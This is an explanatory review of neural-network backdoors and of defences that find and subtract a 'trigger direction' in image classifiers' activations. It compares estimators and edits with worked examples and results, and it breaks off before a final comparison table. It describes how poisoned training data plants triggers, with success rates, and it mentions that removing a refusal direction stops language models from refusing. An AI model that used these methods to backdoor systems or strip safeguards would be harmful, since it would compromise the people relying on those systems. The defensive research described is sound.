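# Trigger directions and class centroids in detecting and removing neural network backdoors

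## Backdoors and the idea of a trigger direction

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network handles ordinary inputs about as well as one without a backdoor, but when an input contains a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the network gives the output the attacker chose. In an image classifier, that output is usually a single label, called the target class. Some papers call backdoors "trojans".

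Attackers can insert backdoors because few users of large networks build every part themselves. Users outsource training to cloud services, download trained models and collect training images from the web, and each of these practices lets a stranger influence what the network learns. The usual check, measuring accuracy on held-out examples, doesn't reveal a backdoor because none of those examples contains the trigger.

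Some researchers look for the backdoor in the network's internal activity. Their central claim is that the trigger shifts this activity by about the same amount in the same direction, whatever the input. If so, a defender can find the direction by simple averaging and use it to detect triggered inputs or cancel the trigger's effect. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

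The standard example is a sticker on a traffic sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) sorted 8,612 photographs of American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop-sign photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. Then they trained a network on the originals and the copies together.

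Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. If those examples include copies of stop sign images with a yellow square added and the label changed to "speed limit", the network learns to reduce its errors on the copies by using the square, because nothing else distinguishes them from correctly labelled stop signs.

The finished network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who checked only that average would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. Accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

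An attacker may need very few poisoned examples. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on face recognition that required no knowledge of the model or the rest of its training data. About 50 poisoned images in a training set of roughly 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker only tampers with training examples, while a malicious supplier can also change the training procedure. An attack that changes labels, as with the stop signs, is called "dirty-label". A "clean-label" attack alters only the images and leaves every label correct, so the poison is harder to notice when someone inspects the data.

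*BadNets* already contains a version of the idea behind trigger directions. Gu and colleagues studied a network backdoored to misread signs at random when they carried a sticker. They averaged the activity of one late layer over clean images and over triggered images, then took the difference. This revealed three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. They then multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 and retrained the network's last layers to read Swedish signs. The larger weights lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs fell much less, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so these neurons were at least partly responsible for the backdoor.

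### The triggers that recur

A yellow square is easy to see, so attackers soon moved on to subtler changes. Nine attacks come up repeatedly in the research on trigger directions.

BadNets and TrojanNN both use a patch as the trigger. The BadNets patch is an arbitrary fixed pattern that replaces a few pixels. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) instead computed the TrojanNN patch. They picked a few internal neurons in a trained model, adjusted the patch's pixels until those neurons fired strongly, and retrained the later layers so that activating them produced the target class. They did not need the original training data.

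The Blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into the image. If x is the image, t the added picture and λ a small number, the result is (1 − λ)x + λt. SIG adds a faint wave of light and dark stripes. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added this signal only to images that already belonged to the target class, which makes SIG a clean-label attack. This required more poisoned images, and on handwritten digits the attack weakened quickly once they altered less than a fifth of that class.

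*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends each image very slightly with one fixed, smooth distortion instead of adding a pattern. Nguyen and Tran also trained the network to give correct answers under other, random distortions, because otherwise it tended to learn stray pixel artefacts instead of the fixed distortion. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of colours by rounding each colour channel, to five bits by default, and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide the banding.

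The FTrojan attack changes an image's frequencies, the fine and coarse ripples that add up to the picture. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) changed one medium and one high frequency in the colour channels of each image block. In pixels, this adds the same faint texture across the whole of every image.

The Input-Aware and SSBA attacks make a different trigger for each image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a second network to generate the triggers, and trains the classifier to ignore any trigger made for a different image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier still labeled 88% of images correctly when they carried another image's trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces SSBA, which hides a short string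 of text in the image as invisible noise. The noise depends on the image, even if the string stays the same.

The table follows the classification in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that supplies the code, and often the trained models, for much of this research.

| Attack | Change to the image | Same pattern in every image? | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
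| BadNets | Visible patch | Yes | Training data |
| TrojanNN | Visible patch | Yes | Training process |
| Blended | Faint, whole image | Yes | Training data |
| SIG | Faint, whole image | Yes | Training data |
| FTrojan | Faint, whole image | Yes | Training data |
| WaNet | Faint, whole image | No | Training process |
| BPP | Faint, whole image | No | Training process |
| Input-Aware | Visible, local | No | Training process |
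| SSBA | Faint, whole image | No | Training data |

WaNet counts as varying because one fixed warp moves different pixels in different pictures. Whether a trigger's pattern is fixed or varying does not determine whether the internal shift it produces is fixed or varying. The same patch can affect the network differently on a dark image and a bright one. Conversely, Input-Aware triggers differ between images, but the network has learned to assign them all the same label, so their effects must become similar somewhere between the pixels and the output.

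### Layers, representations and logits

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list on. The list a layer outputs is the network's hidden representation of the input at that layer. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the space of all possible representations at a layer is that layer's latent space.

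When a network processes a photograph of a stop sign with and without the trigger sticker, the two versions correspond to two points at any chosen layer. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) call the arrow from the clean point to the triggered one the trigger displacement in *Kill it with FIRE*. The average of these arrows over many photographs is the trigger direction at that layer. Researchers without matched pairs of images work with centroids, which are mean positions. The clean centroid is the mean representation of trigger-free samples from all classes, and a class centroid is the mean for one class.

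The last step in most classifiers is linear. If h is the final hidden representation, the network computes one score, or logit, for each class c:

logit(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

Here w(c) is a list of weights for the class, b(c) is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The class with the highest logit wins. Adding a displacement d to h changes the logit for class c by w(c) · d, which does not depend on h. At this last step, a fixed displacement therefore changes each class's logit by the same amount for every input, and whether the label flips depends only on how far ahead the original class was. This is not guaranteed at earlier layers, because the nonlinear functions that come after them can stretch or flatten the same displacement differently for different inputs.

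A vision transformer, which uses the same basic architecture as today's language models, cuts an image into square patches and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, plus a vector for an extra class token whose final value usually goes to the classifier. Each block of the network computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, treat it as a space in which each feature the model has learned corresponds to a direction. A large model can learn more features than the space has dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and deleting one may disturb others.

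### Measuring an attack and a defence

Researchers describe the results of most experiments with three percentages. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's output. Researchers often leave out images that already belong to the target class, as Barni and colleagues did with their digit images, because those would inflate the figure. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. Ahlers and colleagues call it poisoned accuracy, and Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy.

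Recovered accuracy is the most demanding of these for a defence. Suppose a defence stops the network from reading stickered stop signs as speed limits, but the network now reads them as warning signs. The attack success rate is zero, but the car still does not stop. Ahlers and colleagues similarly note that detecting and discarding suspicious inputs is not enough for a vehicle, which must read the sign in front of it correctly and at once. Even a perfect repair may leave recovered accuracy somewhat below clean accuracy, because the trigger can cover or distort part of the picture.

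### Why researchers expected a direction

The idea of a trigger direction came from the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim elsewhere in machine learning that networks encode human-understandable features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces this claim to regularities that Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 in word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the familiar example that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". The same change of gender seems to correspond to one direction, whatever the starting word.

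Backdoor research borrowed most directly from a study of how chatbots refuse requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers extracted one vector per model as a difference between two averages. Removing that direction from the model's activity largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Karayalçin and colleagues searched for a trigger direction in the same way. Ahlers and colleagues drew on image generators, where moving along a direction in latent space can change a single attribute of a picture.

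None of this shows that a trigger has to behave the same way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear, from a strong form, that nearly all are, and warns that directions can drift from layer to layer. Even refusal now looks less simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along them led to a similar trade-off between refusing too little and too much.

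Backdoors have one advantage as a test case, which is that the feature can be defined exactly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* argues that a claim about linearity means little without a fixed model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. "Refusal" is hard to define exactly, but a trigger is whatever the attacker's procedure adds to an image. An experimenter who knows the procedure can apply it to any image and compare the result with the original.

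### The five premises

Ahlers and colleagues state the hypothesis in a fairly careful form: at some depth in the network, the displacement becomes coherent enough for a single direction to approximate it. Using that direction for defence takes more than this. The full case rests on five premises:

1. The shift is consistent. At some layer, the trigger moves the representations of different inputs by much the same amount in the same direction.
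2. Averages can estimate it, preferably without the attacker's trigger in hand.
3. It separates triggered inputs from clean ones.
4. Removing it removes the backdoor, so that triggered inputs get their true labels back.
5. It belongs to the trigger and to nothing else the model needs.

These claims need separate tests because some can hold while others fail. Any set of arrows has an average, even if they point in such different directions that the average describes none of them. A shift could be perfectly consistent but too small to notice beside the ordinary difference between a muddy stop sign and a clean one. A direction could also mark the trigger reliably without the later layers using it to choose a label, in which case deleting it would leave the backdoor working.

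The last premise is the least obvious. The sticker is meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, so the direction from clean to triggered stop signs may partly overlap with whatever the network uses to recognise real speed-limit signs. If it does, removing that direction would also make the network worse at recognising the real ones.

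## Estimating the direction from means, and three ways to remove it

The trigger displacement compares each image with itself. If h(x) is the representation of an image x at some chosen layer, and T(x) is the same image with the trigger added, the displacement is

d(x) = h(T(x)) − h(x)

and the simplest estimate of the trigger direction is the average over N images, the paired mean:

m = [d(x₁) + d(x₂) + … + d(x_N)] / N

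To compute it, a defender needs the trigger, or a set of images both with and without the trigger, and hardly any real defender has either. Other estimators replace the triggered images, the clean images or both with something easier to get, which can make the estimated vector's direction, length or both inaccurate.

### Matched pairs

Researchers mostly use the paired mean to study backdoors. Ahlers and colleagues computed it from 100 pairs at each of five layers, so that they could attribute a bad result to the layer and not to a poor estimate. Karayalçin and colleagues say that knowing the trigger in advance is unrealistic and that they do not offer the method as a defence. They average either the class token's vector alone or the concatenated vectors of all the tokens. The second version gives a separate shift for each patch of the image, so it can capture a sticker that has a large effect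 in one corner and a small one elsewhere.

There is a formal reason to prefer the mean. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, studied how to steer language models by adding a vector to their activity, and proved that no other single vector fits a set of matched pairs better in the least-squares sense. The proof is short. For any candidate vector v, the average squared error splits into two parts:

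average of ‖d(x) − v‖² = average of ‖d(x) − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

The bars denote length. Choosing v = m makes the last term zero. The term before it measures how much the displacements differ from one another, and it does not contain v, so no single vector can reduce it. The mean is therefore the best single shift, though not necessarily a good one, and Im and Li warn that it may suit some individual samples badly.

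In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) instead stacks the pairs' displacements as the rows of a matrix and takes its top right singular vector, which is the unit vector u that maximises the average of (d(x) · u)². If all the displacements are the same, u points along them, as the mean does. If they vary a great deal, u can point along the variation instead. For example, the displacements (7, −1) and (−1, 7) have the mean (3, 3), but their top singular vector lies along (1, −1), at right angles to the mean. Singular vectors also always have length one, so they don't show how large the displacements are. However, further singular vectors describe other directions of movement, so a defender can delete several directions at once.

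Principal component analysis is similar to taking the top singular vector, but it subtracts the mean first, which removes the shared displacement we want to estimate. Im and Li point out that if every displacement is identical, no variation remains and the first principal component is undefined. With displacements of (4, 2) and (2, 4), the top singular vector correctly lies along (1, 1), while the first principal component lies along (1, −1). Im and Li compared the methods on a Llama chat model and seven behaviours, and the mean did best on all seven. When they steered the model towards refusing, it gave the intended answer to 90% of multiple-choice questions with the mean and 64% with the first principal component of the differences.

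### Centroids from different images

Suppose the defender has some images that carry the trigger and some that do not, but they show different scenes. Ahlers and colleagues then average each set separately and subtract:

centroid difference = poisoned centroid − clean centroid

The poisoned centroid is the mean representation of the triggered images. To see when this equals the paired mean, note that every triggered image would have had some representation without its trigger, even though the defender never observes it. Let s be the average of those unobserved representations and c the clean centroid. The poisoned centroid is then s + m, so

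centroid difference = m + (s − c)

The bias, s − c, is the difference in ordinary content between the two sets of images. It is zero if the sets contain the same images with and without the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, adding the trigger to images that the network classified correctly and subtracting one average from the other. It then rescales the result to length one, which keeps the direction and discards the distance. The bias is also zero, apart from sampling noise, if both sets are random draws from the same mixture of scenes, but an attacker need not provide such a draw. If stickers appear only on stop signs, or only at night, the estimate will partly reflect those features as well as the trigger.

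A similar problem arises in language models, because the trigger changes the text the model writes, and that text also changes the activity. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) averaged activity over the words of the response, then subtracted the average for ordinary samples from the average for triggered ones. If the responses in the two sets differ, part of the difference between the averages comes from the text rather than the trigger.

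Mistakes in sorting the images cause a simpler bias. If a fifth of the supposedly triggered images are really clean, and otherwise similar to the rest, the poisoned centroid moves a fifth of the way towards the clean one, which shortens the estimate by a fifth. Ahlers and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes on FIRE, their method for repairing representations while the network is running. With a fifth of the images wrongly flagged, FIRE's recovered accuracy on the tenth image was about four percentage points lower, averaged over seven attacks.

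### Blurring the trigger away

A defender can also manufacture a rough substitute for the missing clean image. Ahlers and colleagues took each triggered image, blurred it slightly and jittered its colours, and averaged the change:

blur estimate = average of [h(triggered image) − h(the same image, blurred)]

This estimate relies on an earlier finding that image corruption damages trigger features more than the features of real objects. If blurring erased the trigger completely and changed nothing else, the estimate would equal the paired mean. Both images in each pair show the same scene, so the mixture of classes no longer matters, and the defender needs no clean images.

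In practice, blurring may only fade the trigger, which makes the estimate too short. It also changes the representation of the sign itself, which adds a component unrelated to the trigger. An attacker can make the direction harder to estimate by training the network on augmented images, which have been randomly blurred, cropped or recoloured. Ahlers and colleagues note that such a network can become insensitive to those changes. Its backdoor may then respond to the blurred trigger as readily as to the sharp one, leaving little difference to measure.

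FIRE therefore mixes the two estimates:

FIRE estimate = λ × centroid difference + (1 − λ) × blur estimate

Ahlers and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Mixing the two estimates makes sense because their errors have different causes. An unusual selection of scenes biases the centroid difference, while a trigger that blurring doesn't remove weakens the blur estimate.

### Class centroids alone

The last estimator does without triggered images altogether. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, reason that the trigger has to carry an image from its true class to the target class, so the line between the two class centroids is a fair guess at the route:

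class direction for class c = target-class centroid − centroid of class c

Amula and colleagues use these directions while fine-tuning the network. Computing them requires a small set of clean labelled images and the identity of the target class, which they infer with an existing tool. Each source class has its own direction. They assume only that triggered images move roughly towards the target-class centroid, not that the images end up near it.

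Amula and colleagues checked this assumption against the real shift in the last three convolutional layers of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. The alignment was very good in the last of these layers, but this is limited evidence for the assumption, because representations close to the output have to favour the target class for the attack to work. The calculation also uses no information about the trigger, and it would find directions between class centroids even in a network with no backdoor.

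### The estimators in two dimensions

An invented example shows how large these errors can be. In it, a layer produces only two numbers per image. Clean images of class A have the mean (2, 0), clean images of class B have the mean (0, 2), and the trigger adds (3, 3) to every image's pair. Triggered A images therefore have the mean (5, 3), and triggered B images have the mean (3, 5). When the example needs a target class, that class has the clean mean (6, 6).

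The cosine in the table measures how closely two vectors align in direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Estimator and data | Estimate | Cosine with (3, 3) | Length compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired mean | (3, 3) | 1.00 | 100% |
| Centroid difference, A and B equally common in both sets | (3, 3) | 1.00 | 100% |
| Centroid difference, triggered images all from A | (4, 2) | 0.95 | 105% |
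| Centroid difference, clean set also includes the target class | (1.33, 1.33) | 1.00 | 44% |
| Blur estimate, if blurring halves the trigger's effect | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.00 | 50% |
| FIRE estimate, triggered images all from A, same blurring | (2.75, 1.75) | 0.98 | 77% |
| Target-class centroid minus class A centroid | (4, 6) | 0.98 | 170% |

The estimate from class A alone has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction and almost the correct length, but subtracting it from the average triggered A image gives (5, 3) − (4, 2) = (1, 1), which is exactly halfway between the two classes. The estimate includes the difference between A and the average image, so removing it also removes the evidence that the image belongs to A. An estimate with a high cosine can still fail this way if its small error lies along a difference that the classifier uses, as it does here.

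Including the target class in the clean set pulls the clean centroid from (1, 1) to (2.67, 2.67), towards where the trigger moves images, so the distance between the clean and triggered centroids shrinks. With K equally common classes, the error is 1/K of the gap between the target-class centroid and the average of the other classes' centroids. Here that is a third of (5, 5). With ten classes and the same gap, it would be a tenth, and the estimate would be (2.5, 2.5). A defender who already has triggered images can usually identify the target class from the label the network gives them, and leave that class out of the clean set to avoid this error.

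An experiment by Abad and colleagues gives some idea of how much the estimate's length matters. They moved the representations of 100 clean photographs along the estimated direction of a BadNets backdoor and recorded the average probability of the target class. It rose from about 7% with no displacement to about 90% at 60% of the full displacement, and was close to 100% at the end. If the curve is much the same in reverse, subtracting an estimate with 44% of the true length would leave a triggered image 56% of the way from clean to triggered, where the model would still usually predict the target class.

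### Three edits

A defender who has estimated a direction r can remove it from a representation h in three common ways. The last two use projection, which deletes the component of h along r, but they measure that component from different points. In the table, r is the true shift (3, 3) and the clean centroid c is (1, 1).

| Edit | Formula | Triggered A image at (5, 3) | Clean A image at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
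| Subtraction | h − r | (2, 0) | (−1, −3) |
| Projection through the origin | h − [(h · r) / (r · r)] r | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Projection about the clean centroid | h − [((h − c) · r) / (r · r)] r | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Subtraction returns a triggered image to its original position. It also damages clean images, which have no trigger to remove, so a defender should apply it only to inputs that a detector has flagged. Ahlers and colleagues use subtraction in FIRE and assume such a detector is available.

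Projection through the origin removes too much. The point (5, 3) equals 4 × (1, 1) plus (1, −1), so its component along the trigger direction is (4, 4). The trigger contributed only (3, 3) of that. The other (1, 1) was already there, because ordinary images in this layer are not centred on zero. The edit deletes both, so it overshoots by (1, 1). It also removes (1, 1) from clean images, which is why both columns of the table show (1, −1). The triggered and clean versions are now identical, but they are where no ordinary image of class A would be.

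If only the final linear layer follows, the overshoot adds the same constant to a given class's logit for every input, which could still change the predicted class when the top logits are close. At earlier layers the effect is harder to predict. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object to the edit's assumption that the origin is a meaningful default at which a feature is absent. Typical activations are often far from the origin. One recurrent language model produced gibberish when they projected through the origin, but wrote coherent text when they measured from a reference point instead.

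*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which the simpler edit, projection through the origin, is right. If the data have a mean of zero, the same variance in every direction and no correlations, it is the smallest affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that removes all linear trace of a feature. The final representations in a standard ResNet-18 contain no negative numbers, so their mean cannot be zero unless every entry is zero. Yu nevertheless tests projection through the origin on a ResNet-18's final representations. He uses real matched pairs (the oracle setting), so the singular vectors come from the best possible data, but using the origin as the reference point can still contribute to a poor result.

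Measuring from a mean predates its use on backdoors. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for erasing a concept, such as gender, from a model's representations, and shows that no linear classifier can detect a concept if, and only if, the examples with and without it have the same mean. The method subtracts the mean of the data, rescales the result so that it varies equally in all directions, finds the component linked to the concept, reverses the rescaling on that component and subtracts it from the original representation.

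The formula can't be applied to backdoors unchanged, because its reference point is the mean of all the data, with and without the concept. In the two-dimensional example, with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, that mean is (2.5, 2.5), and LEACE would send both (5, 3) and (2, 0) to (3.5, 1.5). A linear classifier could no longer detect the trigger, but the triggered image would have moved only halfway back, and the clean one would have moved the same distance toward it. To repair the triggered image without changing the clean one, the reference point has to be the clean centroid, as in the projection that Ahlers and colleagues tested.

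Kim and colleagues handle the origin differently. Before using their direction r, they remove any component along the mean of ordinary activity. The ordinary mean then has no component along r, so projecting through the origin gives the same result as projecting about that mean. However, any part of the trigger's shift that lies along the ordinary mean stays in place. In the two-dimensional example, that would be the whole shift, since (3, 3) is parallel to (1, 1), and the procedure would leave no direction to remove. With thousands of dimensions, the overlap need not be large.

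Subtraction and projection about the clean centroid both give (2, 0) in the table, but they can give different results for other images. Suppose a triggered image of class A is at (6, 4). It might be an unusual A image that would have been at (3, 1) without the trigger and received the normal shift. Subtraction then restores it exactly, while projection moves it to (2, 0) and erases what was unusual about it. Or it might be a typical A image, originally at (2, 0), that the trigger pushed by (4, 4). Projection then restores it exactly, while subtraction leaves it at (3, 1). Both cases produce the same point, so no edit based on that point alone can restore both. Subtraction is likely to work better if the trigger's push is constant, and projection if the push varies in strength and clean images differ little along the trigger direction.

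Neither condition holds for every attack. Ahlers and colleagues found that projection about the clean centroid improved FIRE's results for BadNets, FTrojan and Blended, but could worsen them for Input-Aware and WaNet. This may be because FIRE works best against those two attacks in deeper layers, where differences between classes are more likely to lie along the trigger direction, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

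Errors in the clean centroid also affect projection about it. If the clean set includes the target class, the centroid is (2.67, 2.67), and projection moves (5, 3) to (3.67, 1.67). Subtracting the shortened estimate of r, (1.33, 1.33), gives the same point. Projection doesn't depend on the length of r, but it moves an image along r only as far as the reference point's position in that direction.

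### Starting from a single triggered image

FIRE works on a stream of flagged images and updates its estimate after each one. At the start of the stream the centroid difference fails completely. With one triggered image x, the poisoned centroid is just h(x), so the estimated direction is h(x) − c. Subtracting it gives

h(x) − [h(x) − c] = c

The repaired image sits exactly on the clean centroid, whatever it showed. In the example, (5, 3) and every other point would move to (1, 1). The network therefore gives every repaired image the centroid's label. When Ahlers and colleagues ran FIRE without blurring against the Blind attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training code, that label happened to be the target class, so recovered accuracy on the first image was zero.

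The image's own content returns as the stream grows. After n images, the current one makes up 1/n of the poisoned centroid, and the repaired representation works out as

c + (1 − 1/n) × [h(current image) − average of the earlier images]

The second image keeps half of its difference from the first, and the tenth keeps nine-tenths of its difference from the average of the previous nine. This helps only if the earlier images were varied. If a car passes ten stickered stop signs in a row, the average of the earlier images is also a stop sign, so the difference is close to zero and the repair keeps returning something near the centroid. A defender who has triggered images only from class A has the same problem.

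Blurring reduces the problem because some of the first image's content survives. With λ at 0.5, FIRE moves that image's representation to the midpoint between the clean centroid and the representation of its blurred copy. If FIRE uses only the blur estimate, the first repaired representation is that of the blurred copy. Ahlers and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced blurring with ShrinkPad, an existing defence that shrinks the image and pads its edges. The combination was exactly as accurate as ShrinkPad alone on the first image, and for six of the seven attacks its accuracy improved as more images arrived.

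Yu accepts the loss of content as part of the design. His own defence moves each flagged representation towards the mean of clean images from outside the target class, rather than subtracting a trigger direction. In the main experiments it moves them all the way to that mean, which reduced the average attack success rate to 7.1% over four attacks on CIFAR-10. However, every flagged image ends up at the same point and receives the same label, so the method can prevent a stickered stop sign from being classified as a speed limit but can't identify it as a stop sign.

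The clean centroid, by contrast, needs very little data. Ahlers and colleagues used 100 clean images by default, then varied the number on CIFAR-10 and measured recovered accuracy on the tenth triggered image. For most attacks, recovered accuracy levelled off at roughly 10 clean images. Part of the reason may be that the poisoned centroid was by then an average of only ten images, and a more precise clean centroid doesn't reduce the noise in that average.

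## Does one shift fit every input, and in which layer?

If a trigger shifts every representation by the same vector, subtracting that vector from a triggered image's representation should restore the correct prediction. Adding it to a clean image's representation should activate the backdoor.

Subtracting the shift is a harder test than adding it, because the image has to return to the region of its own class, which may be one of a hundred. When the shift is added, the image can end up anywhere the network labels as the target class, so a shift that is too long or slightly wrong in direction usually still works.

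### Subtraction with matched pairs

Ahlers and colleagues ran the subtraction test in the oracle setting. They subtracted the paired mean of 100 displacements from the representations of triggered images, one layer at a time.

They tested seven attacks on an 18-layer ResNet and a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and on an 18-layer ResNet trained on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. In each of the 21 resulting configurations, they measured recovered accuracy at five depths: after the first convolution (the network's first layer) and after each of the four blocks of layers that follow.

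Subtracting each image's own displacement would return its representation exactly to the clean position, including any content hidden under a sticker, and the network would be as accurate as on clean images. Any shortfall in recovered accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from using one average displacement for every image. The rest is the small error in estimating that average from 100 pairs.

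The table gives the results for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, in percent. Without a repair, recovered accuracy was below 6% for every attack.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| FTrojan | 93.6 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 55.1 | 38.9 |
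| Blind | 80.2 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| BPP | 91.0 | 0.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 66.6 |
| WaNet | 91.2 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Input-Aware | 91.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

At the best of the five depths, recovered accuracy came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 configurations. One of those ten, the Blind attack on traffic signs, is weak evidence because the attack never trained properly. Its success rate was only 53%, and the network's clean accuracy was 57%. The worst result was for Input-Aware on traffic signs, where recovered accuracy was 84.10% and clean accuracy was 97.51%.

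These are good results for a single vector, but they depend heavily on the layer. For Blended, recovered accuracy falls from 92.97% after the first convolution to 50.55% after the last block. For Input-Aware, it rises from 2.66% to 88.13%, and for WaNet, it peaks in the middle layers.

The best depth for each attack hardly changed between configurations. It was always the first convolution for Blended and FTrojan, the second block for WaNet and BPP, and the last block for Input-Aware. This suggests that the attack determines the best depth, though two closely related networks and two datasets are limited evidence for a general rule. Ahlers and colleagues identified the best depth by comparing the repaired labels with the true ones, which a defender can't do in practice.

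### Why the best layer differs

Simple arithmetic explains most of the first-convolution results. A convolution is a linear operation, so subtracting the average displacement just after the first one has the same effect as subtracting the average change in the pixels. FTrojan adds nearly the same texture to every image, and subtracting the average removes almost all of it. Blended mixes a small share λ of a picture t into each image x, so the average change is λ(t − x̄), where x̄ is the average photograph. Subtracting this leaves

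(1 − λ)x + λt − λ(t − x̄) = (1 − λ)x + λx̄

A faint average photograph replaces the Hello Kitty cartoon. With BadNets, a small smudge replaces the sticker, in the average colours of the pixels the sticker covered. A network can easily classify images with such minor damage.

By the same arithmetic, subtracting the average change should fail against the other attacks, because that average is close to zero and removing it changes very little. WaNet's warp brightens a given pixel in some images and darkens it in others, so the changes largely cancel. BPP's rounding errors also largely cancel, and Input-Aware uses a different pattern for each image.

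High accuracy after the first convolution is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned a consistent backdoor direction, because a fixed pattern would shift the first layer of a network without a backdoor just as consistently. WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware provide better evidence. Their pixel changes have little in common from one image to the next, so the consistency has to arise inside the network. For WaNet, recovered accuracy rises from 7.3% after the first block to 89.7% after the second. The second block seems to turn many different local distortions into one common signal.

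In the last layers, the trigger can lead to a common destination without producing a common displacement. Suppose every triggered image ends up at the same point p, because the network is about to give them all the same label. The displacement of an image x is then p − h(x), and the average displacement is p − c, where c is the average clean representation of those images. Subtracting it gives

p − (p − c) = c

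for every image, so repaired stop signs and repaired speed limits become identical. Real networks need not go that far, but the results for Blended and FTrojan move in this direction. On traffic signs, FTrojan's recovered accuracy was 97.9% after the first convolution and 9.7% after the last block.

Ahlers and colleagues conclude that repair works best at the earliest layer where the trigger has become a stable shift, before later layers discard the image's content. They contrast this with earlier research that found backdoors most distinctive in the second half of a network. The two findings are compatible because triggered images are easier to detect when they cluster together, but harder to tell apart from one another.

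Input-Aware fits this account less well. Subtraction works best against it after the last block, so its triggered representations must still contain much of the original image there. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that different triggers become stable at different stages, but they did not test why this one stabilises so late.

Editing one layer also leaves the earlier layers unchanged. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a ResNet-18 backdoor with a one-layer edit, but the earlier layers still stored the trigger and the backdoor returned within ten training steps.

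### Repairing a stream of images

FIRE turns subtraction into a defence that needs neither matched pairs nor advance knowledge of the best layer. It starts from the clean centroid at each candidate layer and then processes every image that a separate detector has flagged:

1. Record the label the network gives the unrepaired image, and make a blurred, colour-jittered copy.
2. At the shallowest layer, add the image and its copy to the running averages and update the estimated trigger direction.
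3. Subtract the estimate and run the rest of the network.
4. If the label has changed, output the new label and stop. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 and 3 at the next layer.
5. If no layer changes the label, output the original one.

The stopping rule makes sense because the original label of a triggered image is usually wrong. However, even a change from one wrong label to another ends the search, so a bad repair in a shallow layer can prevent a good one in a deeper layer. The averages for deeper layers also include an image only if repairs in the shallower layers failed to change its label, so those estimates improve more slowly.

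Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE with ShrinkPad and ZIP, two defences that alter the image itself. ZIP cleans each image with a pretrained diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The table shows recovered accuracy, in percent, for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The second column repeats the best result with matched pairs.

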